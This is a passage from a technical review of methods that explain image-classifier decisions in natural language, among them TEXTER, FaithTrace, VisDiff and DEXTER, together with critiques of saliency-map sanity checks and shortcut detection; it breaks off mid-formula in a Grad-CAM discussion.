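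There is less evidence that the translation is accurate. To test this, Sammani and Deligiannis left 100 classes out of the small network's training, then used its predicted weights to classify pictures among all 1,000 classes. For ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, they correctly classified 33% of the pictures from the left-out classes, compared with 13% for the best earlier method. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer classifier, the figure was only 3%. The test also covers only class names, while an explanation needs phrases for parts and colours, such as "red eye". The network was not trained on any such phrases.

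They also compared their sentences with those of models trained on written explanations, including NLX-GPT. The main measure was CLIP-Score, which is based on how similar a text and a picture are in CLIP's space. For ResNet-50, their method scored 30.6 and the trained models at most 28.5. But the program uses CLIP-Score to choose among its 20 sentences, which partly accounts for its high score. This choice also favours the sentence that best describes the picture according to CLIP, which has no information about the classifier's decision. Another measure, which the program did not select for, was how similarly the classifier responds to the original picture and to one generated from the sentence. On this measure, their method scored 0.708 and the best trained model 0.710.

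### From what is visible to what affected the label

Both methods compare text with the feature vector of the whole image. That vector also contains information that had no effect on the winning class. In examples from Yamauchi and colleagues, Text-to-Concept (the method of Moayeri and colleagues) returned "cushions" for a photograph labelled "cat", and "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel" for one labelled "person".

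The invented grebe classifier, with its score of 4 × water + 0 × red eye, shows why this happens. The feature vector for a picture of a red-eyed grebe on a lake is (1, 1). Suppose the translation is perfect, so that "lake" becomes (1, 0) and "red eye" becomes (0, 1). Both phrases then have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the picture. Text-to-Concept never uses the head's weights, so it ranks the two phrases equally even though only the water affected the label.

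TEXTER, the method that Yamauchi and colleagues propose, uses the head to select features before translating them. It starts with integrated gradients, a technique that divides a class score among the coordinates of the feature vector, or neurons. If F_c turns a feature vector z into the score for class c, and z′ is a baseline vector, neuron j receives the contribution

s_j = (z_j − z′_j) · (1/M) Σ_m ∂F_c(z′ + (m/M)(z − z′)) / ∂z_j

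The sum runs over M = 100 steps on the straight line from an all-zeros baseline to z. When the head is linear, the gradient is the same at every step, so the formula reduces to s_j = z_j · w_cj, the neuron's value times its weight. In the grebe example, the water neuron gets 1 × 4 = 4 and the eye neuron gets 1 × 0 = 0.

TEXTER keeps the six neurons that contribute most to the predicted class's score. These neurons don't necessarily distinguish that class from the class with the second-highest score. A neuron for red eyes could be among the six even if it raised the scores for the western grebe and Clark's grebe equally.

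The next step turns the six neurons into an image that can be matched with words through CLIP. Feature visualisation starts from an artificial image and repeatedly adjusts it to make the chosen neurons respond as strongly as possible. TEXTER's variant fixes the strength of each spatial frequency and changes only how the frequencies line up, which keeps the result closer to a natural image. After 512 rounds, the result is what Yamauchi and colleagues call a concept image. TEXTER crops six patches from this image, passes them through the classifier's encoder and the affine map, and ranks the candidate phrases by their average similarity to the patches. For the cat, the top phrase was "whisker spots". For the person, the top three were "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

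The photograph influences the concept image only through the choice of neurons. If a neuron responds to both whiskers and striped fur, the concept image may show stripes, and the resulting phrase may mention them, even when the cat in the photograph has none. TEXTER's attempt to be faithful to the classifier therefore makes it less certain that the phrase accurately describes the photograph.

### Separating mixed features

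Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common, and they are a particular problem in vision transformers (ViTs), which process a picture as a grid of patches. TEXTER therefore adds a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the feature vector as a combination of many more features, only some of which are active at once. Its encoder computes

Ψ(f(x)) = TopK(W_enc(f(x) − b_pre))

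where TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A decoder matrix W_dec turns the result back into a feature vector, and training minimises the reconstruction error ‖f(x) − W_dec Ψ(f(x))‖². The new vector is eight times as long as the old one and keeps 10% of its entries. TEXTER then picks its six contributing features from this longer vector instead of from the original neurons.

Yamauchi and colleagues checked the concept images by passing them back through the classifier. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they counted how often a concept image received the same label as the photograph it came from.

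| Classifier | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

DINO trains an encoder without labels. The autoencoder makes the method workable for transformers, but it makes the concept images worse for the two ResNets.

A high rate of matching labels is necessary, but it is easier to achieve than it may appear. The program selects features because they raise the score of a class, then creates an image that excites them, so one would expect the classifier to assign that class. A match confirms that the concept image contains enough evidence for the label, but not that the photograph contained the same evidence. For the ViT, the top label nearly always matched, yet the full lists of class scores for the photograph and concept image had a cosine similarity of only 0.44.

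### Scoring the phrases

To compare methods, Yamauchi and colleagues took the top three phrases from each and computed their CLIP-Score. They used two datasets: PASCAL VOC, whose photographs often contain several objects, and ImageNet, where one object usually dominates. The "random" column gives the score for three phrases drawn at random from the same list of candidates. These are the results for ResNet-50:

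| Phrases compared with | Random | Text-to-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEXTER's concept images (PASCAL VOC) | 0.2050 | 0.2073 | 0.2271 |
| TEXTER's concept images (ImageNet) | 0.2306 | 0.2309 | 0.2376 |
| Original photographs (ImageNet) | 0.3079 | 0.3174 | 0.3108 |

TEXTER scores higher when the phrases are compared with its own concept images, and Text-to-Concept scores higher when they are compared with the original photographs. Each method chooses phrases for their similarity to the kind of image on which it scores higher. The scores therefore confirm that both methods find the phrases they are designed to find, but not which method better describes the reasons for the classifier's predictions.

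The differences are also small, partly because Yamauchi and colleagues insert the phrases into "a photo of [class name] showing …", so the class name raises the scores of even random phrases.

Another test in the same paper is less circular. A separate model, CLIPSeg, locates the region of the photograph that matches each phrase, and the program gradually adds that region to a blank image or deletes it from the original. If the phrase names something important, adding its region should quickly raise the class score and deleting it should quickly lower it. For ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.490 for adding, against 0.481 for Text-to-Concept and 0.482 for random phrases. For deleting, where lower is better, the scores were 0.280, 0.308 and 0.300. TEXTER also did best on the other four classifiers. These results are modest evidence for TEXTER, and they suggest that Text-to-Concept's phrases were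 no better than random ones for ResNet-50. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that the test can't distinguish phrases that cover the same region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

### Measuring a phrase's effect on the class score

In 2026 the same team published a successor, FaithTrace, which drops the concept image. Yamauchi and colleagues object that TEXTER still ranks phrases by similarity in CLIP's space. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, Text-to-Concept and TEXTER returned "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", phrases that would fit many birds. FaithTrace returned "orange mottled plumage".

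FaithTrace ranks each phrase by how much it would change the class score. For a phrase t, it finds the direction v_t in the classifier's feature space that most quickly increases the similarity between the translated features and the phrase. It then measures how fast the class score rises in that direction:

influence(t) = ∇g_c(z) · v_t / ‖v_t‖

Here ∇g_c(z) is the gradient of the score for class c with respect to the features. For a linear head, it is the weight vector w_c.

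In the grebe example, the features are (1, 1) and the weights are (4, 0). The quickest way to make (1, 1) more similar to "lake" (1, 0) is to add water and remove red eye in equal amounts, which is the direction (0.71, −0.71). The influence of "lake" is 4 × 0.71 = 2.83. For "red eye", the direction is (−0.71, 0.71) and the influence is −2.83. FaithTrace would therefore correctly choose "lake", which Text-to-Concept could not find.

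The score of −2.83 for "red eye" is misleading, however, because it suggests that a red eye counts against the grebe. The eye had no effect on the label, so its score should be 0. It comes out negative because cosine similarity depends only on direction, so moving towards "red eye" also means moving away from "water".

Yamauchi and colleagues report how often a method's top phrase has a negative influence, which they interpret as not supporting the prediction. For ResNet-50, 39% of Text-to-Concept's top phrases had a negative influence, compared with 25% of TEXTER's and 3.6% of FaithTrace's. The figure for random phrases was 86%, even though they all came from a list written to suit the predicted class. Many of these negative scores may belong to phrases that were merely irrelevant. The comparison also favors FaithTrace, because FaithTrace selects phrases by the same influence score used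 to evaluate them. The comparison between the two older methods does not have this problem. TEXTER did better than Text-to-Concept on four of the five classifiers but worse on DINO ViT-S/8, where 63% of its phrases had a negative influence, compared with 49% of Text-to-Concept's.

The most persuasive example for FaithTrace is its explanation of why a classifier labelled a photograph of a jay as a little blue heron. FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat", while Text-to-Concept gave "bird in motion". Most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the habitat is a plausible shortcut that a developer can investigate.

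### Where the candidate phrases come from

TEXTER and FaithTrace can only return phrases from their concept bank. The bank contains 130 phrases per prediction, each one to three words long, from two sources:

- GPT-3.5, a language model, writes 100 phrases from the name of the predicted class alone.
- Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts pictures, writes 30 phrases from the photograph and the name of the predicted class.

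The prompts call for features that help distinguish the class and do not allow the class name in the answer. They also call for context, such as the background, which is why a phrase like "wetland habitat" can appear.

Most phrases in the bank describe the predicted class, so almost any choice sounds reasonable, and even a random one will often be domain-correct. In one of TEXTER's examples, a classifier labelled a water snake as a stick insect, and TEXTER explained the label with "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the classifier mistook twigs in the background for an insect's limbs. That could be true, but a language model asked about stick insects would probably list slender antennae whatever the photograph showed.

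An unexpected cause is much harder to find. If a classifier recognises a species by a photographer's watermark, GPT-3.5 is unlikely to list "watermark" among the features of that species. Qwen might detect the watermark in the photograph, but it is prompted for features that distinguish the class, not for everything visible. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that a method cannot retrieve words that are not in the bank, and they suggest treating uniformly low similarities as a warning that the bank is too narrow. Some entries are not visual. For a bee-eater (a colourful bird), one of the older methods returned "distinctive chirping sound".

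The bank is more useful for comparing classifiers. Two classifiers that predict the same class for the same photograph can share a bank, so any difference between their phrases must come from the classifiers or from the steps that translate their features. For the same photograph of a goldfish, two ResNets got phrases about bright orange colour and DINO ViT-S/8 got "glass aquarium".

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, 2026) tie the phrases more closely to the classifier's activations. A language model proposes 25 phrases for a class. For each position on a grid, the program draws a small red circle on the picture and uses CLIP to score every phrase against the circled version. The scores form a matrix S of positions by phrases. The program then looks for a non-negative matrix B that makes S · Bᵀ as close as possible to the classifier's activations at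 those positions. Each column of B is a pattern of activations with a phrase attached. For a new picture, the program keeps B fixed and works out how much of each pattern is present.

In a test on 500 ImageNet classes, the reconstructed activations led to the same predictions as the originals. Removing the highest-ranked patterns disrupted the predictions slightly less than with the best method without names (0.902 against 0.939), while adding them restored the predictions slightly better (0.973 against 0.952). When Akash and colleagues let the program learn S freely instead of fixing it with CLIP, the predictions stayed accurate, but removing the highest-ranked patterns disrupted them much less. The phrases therefore affect which patterns the program finds.

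The resulting names may be wrong. If watermarks produce part of the activations and "watermark" is not among the 25 phrases, the program will fit that part as closely as it can with the patterns of other phrases. The percentage it gives each phrase is the phrase's share of the reconstructed activations, not of the class score.

### Describing individual features

TextCAM, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), depends less on the predicted class. It builds on class activation mapping, which makes an attribution map by adding up the activation maps of a network's channels, each weighted by its importance for the class. To represent a channel's meaning, TextCAM collects the training pictures that activate the channel most and least, and finds the direction in CLIP's space that best separates the two groups. It multiplies each channel's direction by the same class weight and by the channel's activation,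 sums the results, and selects a few words that together match the sum. Its general vocabulary is a long list of colours, textures, shapes, objects and abstract concepts that ChatGPT wrote without being told any class.

Zhao and colleagues tested TextCAM in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained two heads on the same frozen encoder, using computer-generated scenes of red and blue cubes and balls. One head classified shape and the other classified colour. The attribution maps for the two heads were nearly identical, since both highlighted the object. For all 100 test pictures per head, TextCAM's top word was the correct shape for the shape head and the correct colour for the colour head. The task was easy, with only six words to choose from, but it shows that text can distinguish between two reasons for a classification when a heat map cannot.

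Describing a channel by the pictures that activate it most has a drawback. If a channel responds to branches, many of those pictures will also contain birds, and the description may mention the birds. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid this by activating a feature directly, without any picture of the thing it represents. They work with vision-language models, in which a vision encoder passes its output to a language model. Their method has four steps:

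1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a layer of the vision encoder, which gives a vector for each of 8,192 features.
2. Give the encoder a blank white image.
3. Add a multiple of one feature's vector to the layer's activations at every position.
4. Ask the language model what it sees.

For one feature, the five most strongly activating pictures led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues then examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active region. When they used heat maps to mark that region, the description from top pictures named an animal and the one from steering named a background for 125 of these features. They picked the 300 features for their large differences, so the figure does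 not indicate how common the mistake is overall.

Across all features, steering alone was less accurate than using top pictures and heat maps. To test a description, Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures from it and checked whether those pictures activated the feature more than random photographs did. For Google's Gemma 3, the generated pictures did so 68% of the time with steering, 79% with top pictures and heat maps, and 84% when the two methods were combined by steering the encoder while it processed the top pictures. Descriptions from steering improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

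Steering needs no concept bank, so it can produce descriptions that nobody listed in advance. But it explains features of an encoder that already feeds a language model. A classifier trained only on images has no such connection, so its features would first need a translation like the affine map, with the same risk of picking up correlates. Explaining a label would also require knowing how much the described feature contributed to the class score.

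## How can a whole classification task be described in words?

Most of the methods above explain one prediction at a time. An auditor using them to learn whether ink on the skin generally raises a lesion classifier's malignancy score would have to read explanations for hundreds of photographs and keep a tally. A task-level explanation saves that work, but a cue that affects one photograph in a hundred will hardly show up in it.

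Agarwal and colleagues give a second reason for wanting such text. A classifier may have learned predictive features that clinicians don't know about, and a list of words could reveal them.

### A classifier as a sum of words

Agarwal and colleagues studied two medical tasks. The first was to tell malignant from benign breast masses in mammograms, with 1,226 training images. The second was to tell melanoma from benign skin lesions that look like it, with 1,467 training images.

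First, CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a vector x, and a program fits a linear classifier to these vectors. The classifier has a single weight vector β and no added constant, so it predicts "malignant" when β · x is positive.

The second step uses 14 adjectives in seven pairs: light and dark, round and pointed, small and large, smooth and coarse, transparent and opaque, symmetric and asymmetric, low contrast and high contrast. Agarwal and colleagues chose them from a longer list of general visual terms that ChatGPT had written. CLIP's text encoder turns each adjective into a vector w_i, and a linear regression finds the 14 numbers c_i that bring the weighted sum

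β̂ = c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + … + c_14 w_14

as close as possible to β. If the fit is good, a picture's score β · x is roughly the sum of the terms c_i (w_i · x). Each term is the picture's match with one word, multiplied by that word's weight. A word with a positive weight therefore counts towards malignancy.

None of the adjectives is medical, and this version of CLIP was not specially trained on medical text. Agarwal and colleagues consider this an advantage because training on expert-written text could hide a classifier's use of shortcuts.

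The classifiers were only modestly accurate. The breast-mass classifier was right for 64.4% of test images, compared with 60.3% for always answering "benign", so it had little skill for the words to explain. The skin-lesion classifier was right for 76.5%, compared with 66.7% for always answering "benign".

For breast masses, the words "asymmetric" and "large" had the highest weights towards a malignant classification, and "round" and "symmetric" had the highest weights towards a benign one. This fits clinical knowledge, since round masses are often benign and malignant ones tend to have irregular shapes. For skin lesions, "low contrast" and "coarse" pointed to melanoma, and "smooth" and "round" to a benign lesion.

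"Low contrast" was harder to interpret, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for training pictures that matched the phrase better than their matches with the other 13 adjectives would predict. They suggest that the phrase reflects a blurred border between the lesion and the surrounding skin, which is a recognised warning sign. They may be right, but uneven colour is also a warning sign, so "high contrast" would have been almost as easy to defend.

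For skin lesions, the regression placed "asymmetric" on the benign side, which contradicts clinical teaching. The classifier may have learned this, but the sign could also be a by-product of the regression. When two words have similar vectors, the weight of one depends heavily on whether the other is included. For example, suppose w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0.8, 0.6) and β = (2, −0.6). The only exact solution is β = 2.8 w_1 − 1 w_2, so the second word gets a negative weight, even though its cosine similarity with β is 0.59 and it would get a positive weight on its own. "Symmetric" and "asymmetric" probably have similar vectors in CLIP's space, so their individual signs are not very reliable.

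### How much of the classifier the words capture

The cosine similarity between β and β̂ was 0.11 for breast masses and 0.10 for skin lesions, which puts the two vectors about 84 degrees apart. The regression makes the error β − β̂ perpendicular to β̂, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

‖β‖² = ‖β̂‖² + ‖β − β̂‖²

The cosine similarity therefore also equals ‖β̂‖ / ‖β‖. Its square is the share of the squared length of β that the words account for, which is 0.11² = 1.2% for breast masses and 0.10² = 1.0% for skin lesions. The other 99% lies in directions that no combination of the 14 adjectives can express.

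Even 14 random directions should do better, since in a space with d dimensions they capture 14/d of the squared length on average. That is 2.7% or 1.8% for OpenAI's versions of CLIP with a transformer image encoder, which have 512 or 768 dimensions. The reported figures may be low because CLIP tends to place pictures and texts in separate regions of the shared space, so a weight vector learned from pictures overlaps little with any text.

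Squared length does not measure influence on the predictions, because pictures of lesions vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A better test would classify the pictures with β̂ alone and check how often the results match those from β. Agarwal and colleagues do not report such a test, so the word list is better read as hints about the classifier than as a description of it.

### Can people use the words?

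Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether people with no medical background could learn the task from the words. Each participant sorted 50 pictures, half of them malignant, without help or feedback. They then read the top three words for "benign" and for "malignant" and sorted the pictures again.

| Task | Participants | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy with the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 12 | 52.2% | 62.0% |
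| Breast masses | 11 | 48.4% | 52.4% |

For melanoma, nine of the 12 participants improved. The average gain was 9.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 19.1, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. For breast masses, participants were near chance both times. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the task was too hard and that the scanned film images were too poor.

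Everyone did the task without the words first, because people who had seen the words could not be expected to forget them for a later session. Practice could therefore explain part of the gain. But accuracy on melanoma barely changed within each session. It went from 52.7% in the first half to 51.7% in the second half without the words, and from 60.7% to 63.3% with them. Practice is thus unlikely to explain the whole gain, though comparison with a second group that repeated the task without the words would have been more convincing.

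The participants' answers counted as correct if they matched the true diagnosis, not the classifier's output. The result is therefore some evidence that the words are correct about the domain. It is little evidence that they are faithful to the classifier, because adjectives from a dermatology textbook would probably have helped the participants too, whatever the classifier used.

### Adding a suspected shortcut to the list

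The same method can check for a particular shortcut. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and leave small metal clips in the breast to show where they took a biopsy. Agarwal and colleagues added "marker" to the skin list and "clip" to the breast list, then looked at the 10% of training pictures that best matched each new word.

| Added word | Malignant among best matches | Malignant among the rest | Weight towards malignancy |
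|---|---|---|---|
| marker | 45% | 32% | 0.11 |
| clip | 57% | 50% | 0.06 |

An auditor needs both the percentages, which describe the data, and the weight, which describes the classifier, because a classifier doesn't necessarily use every correlation in its training pictures. The weight of "marker" was about as large as those of the other top words for malignancy. With roughly 147 pictures in the top tenth, a gap of 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for "clip" is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

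The best matches for "marker" showed ink, but some showed the markings of a ruler that doctors use to measure lesions. The word therefore revealed an artefact that nobody had asked about, but the auditor can't tell from its weight whether the ink or the ruler matters. The weights also come from the same kind of fit that captured about 1% of the classifier, so "marker" is a hypothesis to test with edited pictures.

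### Describing the difference between two sets of pictures

Someone had to think of "marker" before the method could find it. VisDiff, which Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, doesn't need a list of candidates. It takes two sets of pictures, A and B, and produces phrases that are more often true of A:

1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes 20 random pictures from each set.
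2. The language model GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences. The program repeats these two steps with new samples and pools the proposals.
3. CLIP scores every picture in both sets against each proposed phrase.
4. The program discards phrases whose scores don't differ significantly between the sets. It ranks the rest by the probability that a random picture from A scores higher than a random one from B.

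This probability is 0.5 for a useless phrase and 1 for one that separates the sets perfectly. Splitting the work this way lets the program handle thousands of pictures, since the language model reads only a few captions at a time.

To test VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues assembled 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote two contrasting sentences, and an image search supplied 100 pictures for each sentence. An easy pair might contrast dogs and cats in a park, while a hard pair might contrast sushi topped with salmon and sushi topped with tuna. GPT-4 also scored VisDiff's answers, giving 1 for a match with the known difference and 0.5 for a partial match. Its scores correlated well with those of four people (0.80).

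| Difficulty | Score of the top phrase | Best score among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | 61% | 80% |

Real image sets are rarely so clean. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the pictures between the sets in the hard pairs, the score of the top phrase fell from 63% to 49%. VisDiff's components also date from 2023, and later work has improved on them. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) reports better descriptions for five of six pairs on which VisDiff failed. *RadDiff* (2026) applies the task to radiology, using 57 pairs of image sets whose differences experts have validated. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies it to objects in driving scenes.

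To study a classifier with VisDiff, one sorts pictures by the classifier's results. Dunlap and colleagues put ImageNet pictures that two ResNets had both misclassified into set A and correctly classified ones into set B. VisDiff's top two phrases were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". They then used a person detector to follow this up. Across classes with similar numbers of pictures with and without people, one ResNet was 67.2% accurate on pictures with people and 70.0% accurate on those without. The other was 68.8% and 72.3% accurate, respectively.

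This confirms the pattern but not its cause, because pictures with people may also be more cluttered. VisDiff has access only to how the classifier's outputs sort the pictures. In the invented grebe example, "water" and "red eye" would both perfectly separate the pictures labelled "western grebe" from the rest. Finding out which one matters to the classifier would require pictures with only one of the two features.

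### Letting the classifier score generated pictures

An image generator can draw a lake without a grebe, and the classifier's score for that picture is direct evidence of how the classifier responds to lakes. Three recent systems search for words from which the generator draws high-scoring pictures. They differ mainly in how much access to the classifier they need.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) uses the classifier's gradients to find words for each class. It starts with a sentence containing gaps, such as "a picture of a …". The language model BERT fills the gaps, the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the classifier scores the drawing for the class under study. *DEXTER* then works backwards through this chain to adjust a vector that steers BERT's choice of words, and repeats the process. Finding the words takes about ten minutes per class. For a full report,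 a vision-language model captions 50 pictures that the classifier assigned to the class, and a second copy of the model summarises the captions and assesses whether the class is biased.

The clearest results come from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. DEXTER's four words for the waterbird class were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", and for landbirds "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard". All eight describe the setting rather than the bird. For a blond-hair classifier trained on photographs with few blond men, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", two of which reflect the known gender bias.

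Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to sort the training pictures into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and trained a new classifier with extra weight on the group that did worst. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% after training with the correct groups. The words were evidently good enough for sorting the pictures, although almost any words for water and land might have worked.

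Shortcuts that nobody planted are a harder test. Salient ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with notes on whether the features that matter most for each class are core (part of the object) or spurious. Carnemolla and colleagues took 15 classes whose top five features were all spurious, including "snorkel" and "space bar", and 15 whose top five were all core. They had Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures from each prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class:

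| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| The class name alone | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| A description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| DEXTER's words | 63.0% | 87.9% |

DEXTER's advantage is almost entirely in the classes with spurious features, as one would expect if its words included cues missing from the class name. But the figures measure only how often the words trigger the class. Carnemolla and colleagues do not count how often the words name the spurious feature recorded in the dataset.

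DEXTER tested the cues in its written reports by adding them to a prompt that contained the class name. The average share of pictures assigned to the class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. The share went up for 20 of the 30 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. Nine classes had started at 100%, so the cues helped in 20 of the 21 classes that could improve. The exception was "rifle", which fell from 85% to 68% when the prompt mentioned people in dark clothing.

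This is good evidence that the cues matter to the generator and classifier together, but some of them may only help the generator. The classifier recognised a puck in none of the pictures drawn from "a picture of a puck", but in 79% of them when the prompt mentioned an ice hockey game. The classifier may rely on the rink, or Stable Diffusion may only draw a recognisable puck when the prompt makes clear which kind is meant.

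The reports are less reliable than the words. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using pictures in which men were over-represented in the younger group and women in the older one. DEXTER's report on the younger class first suggested biases in skin tone and facial features that nobody had introduced, and only then mentioned a "slight focus" on men. The captions were meant to include each person's ethnicity, which may be why skin tone came up. People who had been told about the gender bias still gave this report an average of 4.2 out of 5 for identifying it.

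### Working from the outputs alone

Many commercial classifiers expose only their output probabilities. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses written feedback instead of gradients. One language model uses the rise or fall in the class's probability to suggest changes to an image generator's prompt, and another rewrites the prompt. The generator then makes a new image, and the classifier scores it. The system also tests single words from successful prompts and keeps the five that score best. The search for one class can take up to 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each, or around four hours on two high-end processors.

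For Waterbirds, UNBOX returned "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Retraining with its words gave 88.6% accuracy for the worst group, close to DEXTER's result, with much less access to the classifier. UNBOX found these words by describing high-scoring pictures and counting the most frequent terms. However, its search began with "a picture of a bird", and image generators often put small birds on branches, so "branch" could be common for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Comparing high-scoring with low-scoring pictures, as VisDiff compares its two sets, would help to rule this out.

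On ImageNet, Carnemolla and colleagues give examples of spurious cues but no success rate. Water, waves and sea animals often triggered "snorkel" in a ResNet, and scenes of typing triggered "space bar" in a vision transformer whether or not the key was visible. Their main scores measure how close the five words are in meaning to the class name, so "waves" would score poorly for "snorkel" even if the classifier relies on waves. They acknowledge that a low score may reflect a biased model. The search also worked poorly for "howler monkey", where the relevant cues seem to be textures in dense foliage that are hard to put into words.

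*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes single neurons instead of whole classes, and requires access to the neurons' activations but not to gradients. A language model reads a list of words with their scores and proposes a new word, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The neuron's average activation on these pictures becomes the word's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general term, the highest-scoring word becomes the neuron's label. About a quarter of these labels were not in the starting list of ImageNet class names. Pictures generated from LINE's labels activated the neuron more than random photographs did 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the next best method.

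Zaigrajew and colleagues also labelled neurons that Salient ImageNet marks as spurious, and set their labels beside DEXTER's for the same neurons:

| Class | DEXTER's labels | LINE's labels, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Patio | porch, chair, window, residence, room | sliding door, oxcart, iPod, golfcart, barber chair |
| Bathing cap | child, shoulder, look, baby, population | head, swimsuit, macaque, shower cap, graduation attire |
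| Seat belt | leg, face, field, railway, park | scooter mower, eye coverings, car mirror, car mirror, car mirror |

The two systems never gave the same label to any of these 15 neurons. Some pairs are compatible, such as "face" and "eye coverings", and a neuron labelled both "window" and "iPod" might respond to framed rectangles. Others, such as "look" and "macaque", would lead an auditor to look for different things. For 15 neurons that respond to core features, the labels were identical twice and close in several other cases, such as "pistol" and "revolver". Agreement was worse on the spurious features, which are the ones an auditor most needs to identify. The dataset only marks these features as spurious, so it can't be used to determine which label is right.

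Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that LINE may work poorly in fields such as medicine, where language models and image generators often lack the necessary knowledge. DEXTER and UNBOX also depend on an image generator. None of the three systems can test whether a melanoma classifier responds to a ruler beside a skin lesion if its generator cannot draw that scene realistically.

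## Is text easier to check than an attribution map?

An attribution map that highlights a grebe's head shows where the classifier's evidence was, but not whether it was the eye, the cap or the bill. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that guessing which feature mattered can leave people with a mistaken idea of what the model uses. The mistake will often make the classifier seem more reliable than it is, since a birder who sees the head highlighted will probably think of the field mark that birders look for there.

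A sharper map would not remove the ambiguity, because an object's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. This is why Zhao and colleagues got nearly identical maps for a colour classifier and a shape classifier.

"It has a red eye" leaves much less to guess than a heat map does, and a birder can compare it with both the photograph and a field guide. A heat map can only be checked roughly. A radiologist will object to heat outside the patient's body, but if the heat falls on a sensible part of the picture, there is nothing more specific to dispute. Text has this advantage only when it is specific, and "Because of its head" would be no better than the map.

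### Does the map depend on the classifier?

This comparison assumes that maps are at least reliable about location. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the weaker requirement that a map should change when the classifier does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing anything the network learned.

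In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps do not reflect the relationship between the pictures and their labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, now one of the most common ways to make a map, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without a classifier or training data.

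Adebayo and colleagues got a more confusing result with two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input. After they randomised several blocks of the network, the maps for a photograph of a junco (a small sparrow-like bird) still showed a recognisable bird. But the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, had become unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the randomisation began.

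The formula for gradient × input explains why. It gives pixel i the score

x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

where x_i is the pixel's brightness and S is the class score. Take a white digit on a black background. Every background pixel has x_i = 0 and scores 0, whatever the network computes. The digit's pixels have x_i = 1, so their scores equal their gradients, which might be 0.3 for one and −0.2 for the next if the weights are random. A display that ignores the signs then shows a glowing digit on a dark background. It looks as if the network has concentrated on the digit, but the shape comes entirely from the picture.

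Later papers found problems with the tests. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome depends on the task. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a different map for a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that random noise maps score very well, because noise looks different every time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a map is good, and failing on one kind of picture does not prove that a method is useless on others.

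A more recent experiment is harder to dismiss. *Feature salience* (2026) compared classifiers trained on images with watermarks that correlated with the label, images with watermarks balanced between the classes, and images with no watermarks. Every attribution method it tested gave watermarks high importance in all three cases. This is probably because the methods highlight bright, high-contrast features whether or not they correlate with the label. For all but one method, brightening a feature raised its importance much more than darkening it did. An auditor who saw a highlighted watermark could therefore conclude that a classifier used a shortcut that was never in its training data.

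### Does the map depend on the class?

A map is supposed to explain one particular label, so the map for "grebe" should differ from the map for "albatross" on the same photograph. How much it can differ depends on how the method works. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of the network, which consists of many channels A_1, …, A_N. Each channel is a small grid of activations covering the picture. The map for class c is

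max(0, α_1 A_1 + … + α_N A_N)

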